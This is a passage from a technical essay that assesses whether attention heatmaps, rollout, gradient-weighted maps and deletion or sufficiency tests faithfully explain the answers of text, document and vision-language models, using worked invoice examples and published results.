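where a larger λ rewards attending to different words more strongly. Unlike Jain and Wallace's weights, the adversary's weights come from one set of parameters that has to work for every text. Such models do exist. On all four datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found adversaries whose F1 was within 0.01 of the original model's and whose weights had an average divergence of at least 0.4 from the original ones. For comparison, the weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have a divergence of 0.37. For a given change in the predictions, though, Jain and Wallace's separate searches had moved the weights much further, and Wiegreffe and Pinter call the earlier result a considerable exaggeration.

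The table is good evidence that learned attention picks out words useful for the task. It is weaker evidence about any single prediction, because a word can be useful to the simple model even if the original model did not depend on it in that text. The adversaries are similarly limited as evidence against attention, because each is a second model with its own parameters and may rely on different words. Both heatmaps could then be correct about what their own models rely on.

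The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that very different weights can accompany the same predictions, and say this should give pause to anyone seeking the one true, faithful explanation in attention. They add that non-uniqueness is no objection if someone only wants a plausible explanation. Jain and Wallace concede that the gradient and leave-one-out are not ground truth, that a prediction may have several good explanations, and that the attention mechanism might rarely produce the alternative weights they found. They also allow that attention might agree better with the other measures on the few most important words, with the many irrelevant ones adding noise to τ. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance. A heatmap offered as proof that a model used a region has to be faithful, so the defence of merely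 plausible explanations does not apply to it.

### A weight has no sign

None of these experiments tested whether a highlighted word counted for or against the prediction. Attention weights are never negative, so a map colours both kinds of evidence the same way. For example, a model might give 1,200.00 a probability of 0.80 while the map is brightest over the subtotal, 1,000.00. If removing the subtotal raises that probability to 0.90 because a competing amount is gone, then the subtotal did affect the prediction, but by making 1,200.00 less likely.

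Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested this by removing the part of the input with the largest explanation weight and recording the change in the model's confidence in its original answer. They counted a violation if the weight was positive and the confidence rose. Removal can leave the model with an input unlike anything in its training, so they averaged the results over three removal methods: deleting the word or image region, blocking attention to it, and replacing it with a blank.

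On VQA 2.0, a dataset of questions about photographs, raw attention had a violation rate of 40 per cent. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which shows whether a slightly larger weight would raise or lower the answer's score and by how much, reduced the rate to 6 per cent. Using only the gradient's sign gave 27 per cent, and using only its size gave 25 per cent, so both contribute to the reduction.

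Liu and colleagues also tested two transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, on questions about photographs. Raw attention from the last layer had an average violation rate of 45.4 per cent, compared with 46.8 per cent for random weights and 43.4 per cent for attention rollout. The best method, which combined attention with gradients in every layer, had a rate of 21.2 per cent. For the single brightest region, raw attention was almost no better than chance at showing whether the region supported the answer.

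The test counts only the direction of a change in confidence, so a rise of 0.001 is as much a violation as a rise of 0.5. The rate therefore does not show how many bright regions seriously counted against the answer. Attention does better on other scores from the same transformers. Removing from 5 to 50 per cent of the input parts, highest-ranked first, lowered confidence by an average of 0.136 when they were ranked by raw attention and 0.028 when they were ranked by random weights. The attention weights evidently contained some information about which parts mattered as a group.

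### From sentences to pages

The objection that encoders mix their input applies more strongly to document models. In the 2019 experiments, a single recurrent encoder was enough to weaken the link between a weight and a word. A transformer mixes its tokens again in every layer, and its weights multiply value vectors that differ in size. Liu and colleagues found that adding layers to simple text classifiers increased violations for nearly every explanation method they tested.

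The premise that attention should agree with other measures is less secure, for pages as well as for text. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) reviews the later debate and cites Neely and colleagues, who concluded that agreement between methods should not be a criterion unless the right explanation is known. On the invoice with two totals, leave-one-out gives both figures a score near zero because the model needs only one of them, while attention may give one a high weight. Leave-one-out is the more misleading measure in this case.

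Many of the 2019 tasks also had yes-or-no outputs, which are unusually easy to reproduce with different attention weights. Reading an amount off a page has far more possible outputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that in Jain and Wallace's results, shuffling the weights had much more effect when the model answered questions about CNN news articles. Where the search did find alternative weights for question answering, the examples put the attention on another occurrence of the same correct word. On an invoice, this would be like moving attention from one printed 1,200.00 to another. Deciding whether a page is an invoice or a receipt is more like the original classification tasks, with clues all over the page and only a few possible answers.

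The reply that attention weights belong to the model that learned them also holds for transformers. Changing the weights in an early layer changes the queries, keys and values in every later one, so a tester cannot swap in new weights and assume that the rest of the computation stays the same. But this defence covers only the weights of individual heads. The base version of LayoutLMv3 has 144 heads, and an attention map that shows their average shows a quantity the model never uses, so there is no reason to expect training to have made it meaningful.

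Work on transformers has not settled the argument. Lopardo and colleagues analysed a classifier with one multi-head attention layer and derived exact formulas for the results of different explanation methods. For one review, the average and the maximum of the attention weights both ranked "popular" as the most important word, but none of the other methods did. The researchers conclude that gradients, and methods that remove words and measure the change in output, give more useful explanations than attention weights. They also cite a study in which a transformer could stay highly accurate even when a layer's attention pattern was nearly random. That study used an artificial language of nested brackets, which is very different from the text of an invoice.

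In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue instead that the formal arguments against using attention weights as explanations are incorrect. They propose "efficient attention", which isolates the part of the attention matrices that is effective in a task, and report that it provides minimally necessary and sufficient conditions for predicting a model's output in language tasks that need context. If they are right, attention can explain some predictions, but only after this correction, which ordinary heatmaps lack. The 2023 survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* considers the debate unlikely to end soon, partly because researchers also dispute the tests.

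The most recent challenge alters the input image rather than the model's attention weights. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, studied the CLIP family of models, which score how well an image matches a text. They altered pixels too slightly for people to notice and shifted explanation heatmaps towards irrelevant parts of a photograph, for example from a bench to the background, without changing the prediction. The maps moved only partly, with the overlap between the highest-ranked patches before and after the attack ranging from 0.45 to 0.87 across models and datasets, where 1 means no change. It is also unclear how much the attack's targeting contributed, since a version without the term for moving the heatmap shifted the top patches slightly more.

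Most of these heatmaps show how similar each patch's vector is to the text's vector, and the rest come from other explanation methods, so the result is not direct evidence about raw attention. A shifted map may still be faithful, because the altered photograph is a new input and the model may process it differently. But the sender of an invoice controls its pixels, so if attention maps of document models are as easy to shift, a reviewer who checks a correct answer against its heatmap could be looking at a region the sender chose.

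## Why the weight on a patch is not its contribution to the answer

A patch's effect on the answer depends on the value vectors, the other heads and the other layers as well as its attention weight. Researchers have proposed corrections for each of these other factors, but the corrections rely on assumptions, some of which fit documents badly.

### The size of the value vector

Suppose one head gives the logo on the invoice a weight of 0.7 and the amount 1,200.00 a weight of 0.2. If the logo's value vector has length 0.1 and the amount's has length 2, the logo adds a vector of length 0.07 to the sum and the amount adds one of length 0.4. A map of the weights is brightest over the logo, although the amount contributes almost six times as much.

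In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring contribution by the length ‖αf(x)‖ instead of the attention weight α. Here f(x) is the value vector multiplied by one more learned matrix, which the model applies before a head's result reaches the token.

"Attention Is Not Only a Weight" compares attention weights with contributions in BERT, a text encoder with 12 layers of 12 heads, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. A token's contribution is its weight multiplied by a vector, f(x), so it also depends on the length of that vector. Averaged over the heads, the standard deviation of the length was 22 per cent of the mean, so equal weights usually meant roughly equal contributions. In the most variable head, however, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest.

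The weight was most misleading for tokens with little content. Earlier research had found that the special marker separating two passages in BERT's input receives very large weights, yet changing them did not affect BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues explained this by showing that the larger the weight on the marker, the shorter its vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. A head can therefore put most of its weight on the marker and still add almost nothing, which supports the view that attending to the marker is a way of doing nothing.

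Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones. A word's rarity had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only 0.06 with its weight. BERT evidently reduces the influence of common words by shortening their vectors, which a map of the weights cannot show. On an invoice, the nearest equivalents of common words are probably blank patches and ruled lines, but this experiment covered only text.

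Correcting a map for the length of each contribution still leaves out direction. Two contributions of length 0.4 that point in opposite directions cancel, but the corrected map shows both as bright. A long vector may also carry something that later layers don't use, such as the typeface of the amount. The correction also applies within one layer, so it doesn't account for content that earlier layers have already moved between tokens.

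### Mixing across layers

By a late layer, the token for the word "Total" may contain information about the amount printed beside it. A last-layer attention map that is bright over "Total" could therefore come from a model that is using the amount.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trace attention back to the input. Let W be the matrix of attention weights in one layer, averaged over the heads, and let V hold the token vectors. If we ignore the value matrices, attention adds WV to what the tokens already had, so the result is V + WV, or (W + I)V, where I is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Halving the sum makes each row add up to 1 again:

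A = 0.5W + 0.5I.

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices, from the last layer back to the first. Take two tokens, "Total" as token 1 and the amount as token 2, and two layers. Each row holds the weights that one token gives to both:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights W | [[0.2, 0.8], [0.6, 0.4]] | [[0.9, 0.1], [0.5, 0.5]] |
| Averaged with the identity, A | [[0.6, 0.4], [0.3, 0.7]] | [[0.95, 0.05], [0.25, 0.75]] |

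In the last layer, token 1 gives token 2 a weight of 0.1. After rollout, token 2's share in token 1 is

0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.38 + 0.035 = 0.415.

Each product corresponds to one path through the layers, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains. The 0.38 represents content that token 1 took from the amount in layer 1 and then kept. The 0.035 represents content that stayed with the amount in layer 1 and moved to token 1 in layer 2. A last-layer map does not show the larger path.

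The result depends heavily on how much the residual connection carries, which rollout sets at exactly half. In this example, the amount's share would be 0.76 if the residual connection were ignored. If the connection carried nine tenths, the share would be 0.089, slightly below the raw weight. In a real model, the split depends on the lengths of the vectors, which rollout does not measure.

To test their method, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer text encoder to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb agrees with "key". They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder, ranked the words by how much this affected the probability of the correct answer, and correlated that ranking with the ranking by attention. The table gives the average correlation for each layer's attention over 2,000 sentences.

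| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw attention matched the words' importance well only in layer 1, where each token still holds mostly its own content. In the last layer, which people often use for attention maps, rollout did much better.

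Attention flow, their other method, treats the weights as capacities and computes the most that could pass from each input token. In the two-token example, it gives 0.45 for the amount and 0.65 for "Total"; these values need not add up to 1. The computation required grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so doubling the number of patches multiplies it by 16, a serious obstacle for pages with thousands of patches.

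The gain from rollout was much smaller on another model, a text encoder fine-tuned to classify film reviews. In its last layer, Abnar and Zuidema found a correlation with gradients of 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Deletion tests on document models are needed to determine whether rollout helps on pages.

These experiments used encoders. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in a decoder, where tokens cannot attend to later ones, rollout favours the start of the sequence. Suppose there are three tokens, and each spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, rollout gives the first two tokens a share of 0.17 each in the third. After two layers, it gives the first token 0.32 and the second 0.24, although the third token gave them equal weights in both layers. The first token's share is larger because the second token also carries content from the first.

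Vision-language models usually process patches from the top of the page to the bottom. Uncorrected rollout would therefore favour the logo over the total at the lower right. Abnar and Zuidema recommend first normalising the weights for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

The published rollout method accounts for residual connections by adding the identity matrix to the attention matrix, though giving each a fixed weight of one half is crude. Two overviews, *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) and *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), wrongly criticise rollout for ignoring these connections. They are right that it leaves out the nonlinear steps between attention layers and that it does not depend on which answer someone wants explained.

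### Relevance for a particular answer

For a given output position, rollout returns the same map whether a user asks why the model answered 1,200.00 or how much support it had for 1,000.00. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) instead starts from the score of one chosen answer. The method passes this score back through the network, dividing it at each step among the inputs that produced it, which gives relevance scores for every attention head. It combines these scores with gradients, removes negative contributions, and carries the rest back through the layers, accounting for residual connections.

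Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, use a simpler gradient-weighted map for vision-language models. They multiply each attention weight A by its gradient and replace negative gradients with 0:

gradient-weighted attention = A × max(0, ∂v/∂A),

where v is the logarithm of the probability of the first answer token and ∂v/∂A is the gradient. Suppose the weights on the subtotal, the total and the logo are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and their gradients are −1, 2 and 0. The raw map is brightest over the subtotal, while the gradient-weighted map gives 0.6 to the total and nothing to the other two.

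On an actual invoice, computing the map for the first token could undo this advantage. If the model writes 1,200.00 one character at a time, the first token is "1", which is also the first character of the subtotal, 1,000.00. More attention to either figure could make "1" more likely, so both could be bright. To separate them, the map would have to be computed for the next digit, where the two figures differ.

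According to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, the method of Chefer and colleagues outperformed maps based on attention alone, for vision transformers and for a text classifier. *In Transformer We Trust?* reproduces examples in which their method outlines only the object that belongs to the chosen class, while rollout also highlights unrelated regions. A clean outline of the right object mainly shows that a map is plausible. The removal test by Liu and colleagues is better evidence for using gradients, because the method that combined gradients with attention in every layer had less than half the violation rate of raw attention.

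A gradient measures the effect of a very small change. When the model is almost certain of its answer, small changes to any weight barely affect the probability, even if covering the amount would change the answer. Stretching the colour scale then magnifies differences between tiny numbers. Removing negative contributions hides the subtotal when attention to it makes the right answer less likely, and someone checking invoices may want to see that effect.

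### Attention sinks

Attention weights have to add up to 1 even when nothing in the input is relevant to a head. Suppose a head responds only to signatures and the invoice has none, so all four patches from the earlier example get a score of −4. Each patch still receives a weight of 0.25.

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied where this spare attention goes in language models. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token of the text received 52 per cent of all attention, and it received the most attention in 76 per cent of all pairs of a head and an attending token. The first token often carries little meaning, and in some models it is always the same start marker. But in a decoder such as GPT-2, it is the only token that all the others can attend to.

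To test whether the softmax was responsible, they added 1 to its denominator:

softmax-1(xᵢ) = exp(xᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)).

The weights can now add up to less than 1. For the four scores of −4, each weight falls from 0.25 to about 0.017, so the head attends to almost nothing. Kaul and colleagues trained two GPT-2 models that differed only in this formula. The first token received 46 per cent of all attention with the ordinary softmax and 4 per cent with the new one. The models performed equally well, so good performance evidently did not require the sink.

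The attention sink is not always the first token. When the first ten tokens could attend to one another freely, a single token still dominated, but it was the fifth. Position therefore influences which token becomes the sink, while the softmax creates the need for one.

In a vision-language model, the first token is usually text that precedes the image, so a map of the page leaves that token out. Visual tokens can also receive attention that has little to do with the question. Zhang and colleagues cite Darcet and colleagues' observation that transformers may use several tokens as registers to gather information about the whole image.

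A register and an idle sink can look the same on a map, but an idle sink, such as BERT's separator token, adds little to the answer, while a register may add a great deal. Much of what a register adds comes from other parts of the page. For example, if a blank patch in the top left corner served as a register, it might store the fact that the page is an invoice, and the map would be bright there.

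Blank margins and corners are plausible places for sinks and registers. Nearly every page has blank patches, so a model can learn during training to recognise them and direct spare attention there. These patches contain little information, so the model loses almost nothing by overwriting them with information about the whole page. The top left corner is also usually the first visual token, and in a decoder every later visual token can attend to it. This reasoning extends results from text to page layouts, so it suggests where to look for sinks but does not establish that a particular document model has them there.

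To test whether high-attention patches affect the answer, one can ask several unrelated questions about the same page and find the patches that get high attention for all of them. Someone with access to the model can then set the attention to those patches to zero and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the patches were probably idle for that question, though another token may have taken over their role. Covering a patch with a white rectangle is a poor test in a white margin because it leaves the page unchanged. The answer stays the same whether the patch is an idle sink or a register holding information the model uses.

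### Averaging over heads

Sinks are especially misleading when a map averages many heads. For example, a layer might have 32 heads and 576 patches. One head puts 0.8 of its weight on the amount and nothing on a blank corner. The other 31 each put 0.3 on the corner and spread the remaining 0.7 evenly over the other patches. The average is then about 0.29 on the corner and 0.026 on the amount, so the corner appears about 11 times as bright, even though one head put most of its weight on the amount.

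Real models have specialised heads. In *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024) examined nine vision-language models on questions that asked how many objects a photograph contained. The heads that attended strongly to the image were concentrated in certain layers. These heads were largely the same within a model family but differed between families. Naming the object to count also activated heads that a more general question did not.

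The overall attention a head gives to the image was not reliable on its own, because the patterns differed between sets of questions. Bi and colleagues therefore also measured concentration, which is high when a head focuses on a few areas. On the invoice, a head could put 0.9 of its weight on the visual tokens but spread it evenly over the page, and those weights would not show where the invoice total is.

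Averaging over layers can mix different stages of writing an answer. In a translation example from Kobayashi and colleagues, a model had written "a" and was about to write "student". Its early layers attended to the German word for "a", and its later layers to the German word for "student". If a document model behaves the same way, a map averaged over all layers combines evidence for the character the model has just written with evidence for the next one.

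Even when only the informative heads are used, their maps show where the model attends, not what it relies on. *Enhancing Part-Level Point Grounding for Any Open-Source MLLMs* (2026) cites work that found only a small subset of heads to be crucial for visual grounding. But a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 maps to choose from, so someone who tries them all on one invoice and keeps the one that is brightest over 1,200.00 will nearly always find a convincing picture. Choosing the heads on other pages and then keeping the selection fixed avoids this problem, but a new model family needs a new selection.

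### Relative attention

Another correction compares the map for a question with a map for a request that could apply to any image. Zhang and colleagues run the model twice on the same image, once with the question and once with the instruction "Write a general description of the image." For each patch, relative attention is

weight for the question / weight for the general description.

Dividing each patch's weight in one attention map by its weight in a second gives a value of 1 to any patch with equal weight in both, so an attention sink no longer stands out. But when the second weight is close to zero, a patch with little weight in either map can get the highest ratio.

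*ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) limits this effect in its maps for models that answer questions about very large photographs. In each layer, it rescales both sets of weights to sum to 1 over the T visual tokens, then adds 1/T to the denominator. The table shows both versions for five of the 576 patches of an imaginary invoice.

| Patch | Question | General description | Ratio | Ratio with 1/T added |
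|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount "1,200.00" | 0.06 | 0.01 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Word "Total" | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Blank corner | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Logo | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Speck of dust | 0.0004 | 0.00004 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

The raw map is brightest over the blank corner and the plain ratio is highest for the speck of dust, but with 1/T added, the amount ranks first.

The finished heatmap involves several more choices. Lin and colleagues average the attention over heads and take it from the tokens of the model's final reply, or from 256 evenly spaced tokens if the reply is long. They average the ratio over only the layers with full attention, which leaves out 24 of the 32 layers in the smaller of their two models. They then cap the highest 1 per cent of values, smooth the result and make low values transparent.

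The weights for the general description come from a different position, the last token of the prompt. A patch could therefore stand out partly because reply tokens attend to it more than prompt tokens do, regardless of the question.

Relative attention does not always locate the evidence better than raw attention. *Constructive Distortion* (2025) compared the two in every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model with 32 layers, using a request for a brief description as the baseline. Relative attention located the relevant region better in the earlier layers, but not in any layer after 18. Raw attention did best in layer 20, where its brightest point fell in the right region about 36 per cent of the time. The choice of layer may matter less when a map only has to indicate a rough area. Zhang and colleagues used relative attention to choose a part of the image to enlarge for the model.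 Averaging over all layers instead of one selected layer changed accuracy on questions about text in photographs from 55.17 to 55.45 per cent for LLaVA-1.5, and from 45.44 to 44.40 per cent for another model, InstructBLIP.

For documents, the general description is a doubtful baseline. A good description of an invoice is likely to mention the total, so the model may attend to 1,200.00 for both requests. If the weight is 0.06 each time, the ratio is about 1 and the amount looks no more important than the blank corner. The correction works only if whatever the two requests have in common is irrelevant, which is least likely to be true of the most important figure on the page. A different baseline, such as "Who sent this invoice?", would avoid this but make the supplier's address dark on the map. The map would then show how attention differs between two questions, and people could easily mistake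 it for a map of what the model needed to answer one of them.

Cao, Gui and Wang (2024), in *Emerging Pixel Grounding in Large Multi-modal Models Without Grounding Supervision*, remove the attention common to all output tokens without a second request. They average the attention over all layers and heads for each token, then subtract the mean map of the whole reply. In a long description of a photograph, this removes patches that have a high weight for every word and keeps those that have a high weight for "cat". An answer of only 1,200.00 has no other words to provide that contrast. If every character of the answer gives the printed amount a weight of 0.06, the mean is also 0.06, and the subtraction leaves zero on the amount.

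## Testing maps on documents by removing parts of the page

A tester can remove parts of the page and see how the answer changes, instead of correcting attention weights. Occlusion covers each region in turn and measures how far the probability of the original answer falls. Plotting these drops over the page produces a new map. A deletion test takes an existing map and removes the regions it ranks highest. If the map is faithful, this should damage the answer more than removing random regions of the same size. A sufficiency test keeps only the highlighted regions and checks whether the model still gives the same answer.

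### Scoring a map of the invoice

Suppose a model gives 1,200.00 a probability of 0.90. Covering the total with a grey rectangle lowers this to 0.20, while covering the logo leaves it at 0.90. Occlusion scores each region by the drop in probability, so the total scores 0.70 and the logo scores 0.

To compare maps in a deletion test, Saifullah and colleagues use the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

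AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], summed over k from 0 to L,

and averaged over all pages. Here f is the probability of the answer to be explained, x⁽⁰⁾ is the full page, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the page after k removals in the map's order, and L is the number of removals. The table applies this to two maps that rank the same four regions differently.

| Removals | Map A removes | Probability | Map B removes | Probability |
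|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 0.90 | nothing | 0.90 |
| 1 | amount "1,200.00" | 0.20 | logo | 0.90 |
| 2 | word "Total" | 0.10 | table of items | 0.85 |
| 3 | table of items | 0.05 | word "Total" | 0.60 |
| 4 | logo | 0.05 | amount "1,200.00" | 0.05 |

For map A, the falls from 0.90 are 0, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.85, which gives an AOPC of 3.20/5 = 0.64. For map B, they are 0, 0, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.85, which gives 0.24. Both tests end with the same regions removed, so the scores differ only because the important ones go sooner with map A.

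Removing regions one after another can reveal evidence that occlusion misses. On the invoice with two totals, for example, occlusion gives each total a score near zero. An attention map that is bright over both totals would do well in a deletion test, because the probability drops sharply once both are removed.

Even with no printed total left, a capable model might answer correctly by adding the subtotal of 1,000.00 to the tax of 200.00. This would show that the model can answer without the total, but it may still have used the total when it was visible.

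### Keeping only what the map highlights

Souibgui and colleagues ran a sufficiency test on Pix2Struct, the model that draws the question as a header above the page. They hid everything outside the highlighted regions and asked the question again. They tested last-layer raw attention, attention rollout, and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to score regions. They also tested a mask from ColPali, a separate model that searches for pages by matching words with image patches.

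Souibgui and colleagues cleaned up every map the same way. They discarded nearly uniform patches, which are usually blank background, drew boxes around the connected regions that remained, and kept the three highest-scoring boxes. The table gives the results for DocVQA and PFL-DocVQA, a second set of document questions. Raw attention and rollout have several rows because the researchers tried several thresholds.

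| Map | DocVQA: page kept | DocVQA: accuracy | PFL-DocVQA: page kept | PFL-DocVQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (whole page) | 100% | 0.56 | 100% | 0.80 |
| Raw attention | 38% | 0.34 | 27% | 0.06 |
| Raw attention | 20% | 0.20 | 17% | 0.04 |
| Raw attention | 8% | 0.07 | 9% | 0.01 |
| Raw attention | 4% | 0.03 | 5% | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 7% | 0.06 | 5% | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 4% | 0.03 | 3% | 0.00 |
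| Grad-CAM | 18% | 0.01 | 16% | 0.00 |
| ColPali mask | 23% | 0.38 | 18% | 0.28 |

Souibgui and colleagues describe rollout as performing poorly, but its masks were much smaller than the largest raw-attention masks. At similar mask sizes, rollout and raw attention perform about the same. Small masks don't explain Grad-CAM's poor result, since it kept 18 per cent of the page and the model still almost never answered correctly.

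The comparison has no random masks, so it is hard to know how informative the attention was. As a rough guide, if the model needed only one small spot on the page, a random mask that kept 20 per cent of the page would include that spot 20 per cent of the time. Raw attention did better than this on DocVQA, where keeping 20 per cent of the page preserved 36 per cent of the original accuracy (0.20 out of 0.56). It did worse on PFL-DocVQA, where keeping 17 per cent of the page preserved only 5 per cent of the accuracy. Even this comparison favours attention, because the clean-up confined the attention masks to printed areas, and random masks confined to those areas would also include the answer more often.

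The ColPali mask shows that a mask can pass a sufficiency test just because it leaves enough of the page to answer the question. ColPali is a different model from Pix2Struct and was given the correct answer along with the question, so its mask cannot show how Pix2Struct found the answer on the full page. Yet Pix2Struct was right more often with this mask than with any attention mask, including the one that kept 38 per cent of the page. Zimmermann and Boussard report in *Needle in a Patched Haystack* that ColPali's maps are fragile and often misleading as explanations of how a model connects patches with words.

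A mask can sometimes preserve the model's answer without leaving enough of the page to support it. For the question "What is the total amount?", the model answered $180,000 on the full page and again with every mask except Grad-CAM's. Souibgui and colleagues warn that matching answers don't necessarily make the masks good, because a model shown only one number will give it as the answer, whether or not there is evidence that it is the total. On the invoice, a mask that shows only 1,000.00 would probably produce the answer 1,000.00. A mask that shows only 1,200.00 would produce the right answer even if the model had originally chosen that number because it was the largest on the page. The test would be more demanding if the mask had to leave several amounts visible.

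The study also compared the model's answers on masked pages with the reference answers instead of with the model's own answers on the full pages. If the model wrongly answers 1,000.00 on the full page, it should give the same wrong answer under a faithful mask, but this scoring counts that answer as a failure of the mask.

### Removing words and patches in order of rank

Raw attention looks much better in the comparison by Saifullah and colleagues. They used 17 metrics to test 13 explanation methods on eight datasets and four models (LayoutLMv3, LiLT, and the text encoders BERT and RoBERTa). The tasks were classifying pages, labelling words on forms and receipts, and answering DocVQA questions.

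For the deletion test, they ranked all the pieces of the input together, removed them starting with the highest-ranked, and subtracted the AOPC of a random order from the result. Their version of the sufficiency test started with everything removed and restored the highest-ranked pieces first. Occlusion covered eight text tokens or a 16-by-16-pixel square at a time, moving by half that width at each step.

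Averaged over the faithfulness metrics, the four best methods were occlusion, raw attention, feature ablation and integrated gradients. Feature ablation removes one word or patch at a time, and integrated gradients adds up gradients as the input changes gradually from blank to complete. Rollout's results varied between metrics, and the simplest gradient methods mostly ranked near the bottom. Many of the differences between methods were not statistically significant, and there were too few observations for DocVQA to test significance between pairs of methods.

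Saifullah and colleagues judge occlusion the most reliable method overall. Integrated gradients often spread importance over the whole page, which made its maps hard to interpret. Raw attention can score only inputs that have their own tokens, so in LayoutLMv3 it cannot score a word separately from its position, whereas occlusion can. Raw attention does take less computation, because it requires only one run of the model, while occlusion requires one for every position of the cover.

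The high rank of raw attention gives only limited support to heatmaps over a page image, because three of the four models receive no image. Their attention weights are on words or, in LiLT, on words and boxes. Of the 32 combinations of model and dataset, eight include an image, and only LayoutLMv3 on DocVQA combines an image with questions.

For LayoutLMv3, the researchers also took the top 10 per cent of pieces under each method and counted how many were image patches.

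| Dataset | Raw attention | Occlusion | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (questions) | 28% | 3% | 0% |
| CORD (receipts) | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| FUNSD (forms) | 2% | 7% | 4% |
| RVL-CDIP (page classification) | 83% | 59% | 18% |

On DocVQA and CORD, raw attention gave the image far more weight than the other methods did, and on DocVQA the gap was especially large for the token that starts the answer. An attention map of these models may therefore highlight patches the model doesn't need, though the FUNSD results show that this doesn't happen on every dataset.

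Part of the gap may come from how the pieces are counted. Raw attention ranks each word once, while the other methods rank its content, its place in the text and its position on the page separately. Even random rankings would therefore produce a gap. On a page with 300 words and 196 patches, the image would make up about 40 per cent (196/496) of the top pieces for raw attention and 18 per cent (196/1,096) for the other methods.

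The individual maps disagree as well. On one DocVQA page where the answer was $23.7, raw attention highlighted the answer, the word "Investment" and some patches at the top of the page. Occlusion highlighted the answer and the words close to it, while integrated gradients put much of the weight on the question. Raw attention also highlighted the top of the page in the other DocVQA sample. Attention sinks could explain this, but Saifullah and colleagues did not test for them. They acknowledge that the three best methods often lead to different interpretations of the same model.

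### Deletion in models that write their answers

*AnswerMap* (2026) reports a deletion test on Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model that writes its answers. The test used 400 questions from TextVQA, a dataset about text in photographs, all of which the model had answered correctly. The researchers divided each image into an 8 by 8 grid, turned the eight highest-ranked cells grey (12.5 per cent of the image), and asked the question again.

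| How the cells were chosen | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | 48.8% |
| Attention combined with gradients | 36.8% |
| Raw attention, selected layer | 18.8% |
| Raw attention, last layer | 18.3% |
| Attention rollout | 9.5% |
| Random cells | 8.2% |

Raw attention found some of the evidence, since it changed about ten percentage points more answers than random cells did. But occlusion changed more than twice as many answers as raw attention did. The selected layer might not be the best one for reading text, because the researchers chose it using a dataset where the task was to locate objects in photographs. On GQA, a set of more general questions about photographs, greying the cells that this layer ranked highest changed 3.0 per cent of the answers, compared with 4.5 per cent for random cells.

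Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about attention in a study of charts, *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*. They combine the attention over visual tokens from all heads and layers into one map for each answer token, and conclude that a deletion metric "validates the causal faithfulness" of these maps.

This conclusion can be compatible with the results on TextVQA. A map that beats random regions contains some information about what the model relied on, but it may still miss much of what occlusion finds. Charts also make deletion harder to interpret. If a tester covers a bar with the background colour, the result is an ordinary chart without that bar, and the answer may change because the model has read the new chart correctly.

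### Why raw attention does well in one study and badly in another

The two document studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Neither gives a good reason to prefer rollout to raw attention, and in both, raw attention did better than simple uses of gradients. They disagree on how good raw attention is, but several differences in their design could explain this.

The size of the mask matters: when Souibgui and colleagues varied the threshold that sets it, the same attention maps gave an accuracy of 0.34 or 0.03 on DocVQA. AOPC has no threshold and uses the map's order over the whole page. A high rank among 13 methods also doesn't mean that a map would make a good mask, since it may only mean that the other methods are worse.

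The kind of model probably matters too, although neither study isolated its effect. In the DocVQA samples, raw attention was strong on the word that LayoutLMv3 marks as its answer. Removing a word makes the model much less likely to mark it, almost by definition. A map that highlights only the answer can therefore get a good deletion score without showing why the model chose 1,200.00 over 1,000.00. The same applies to labelling words on a form when attention falls mainly on the word being labelled. Pix2Struct instead writes its answer one token at a time and has to read the characters from the pixels.

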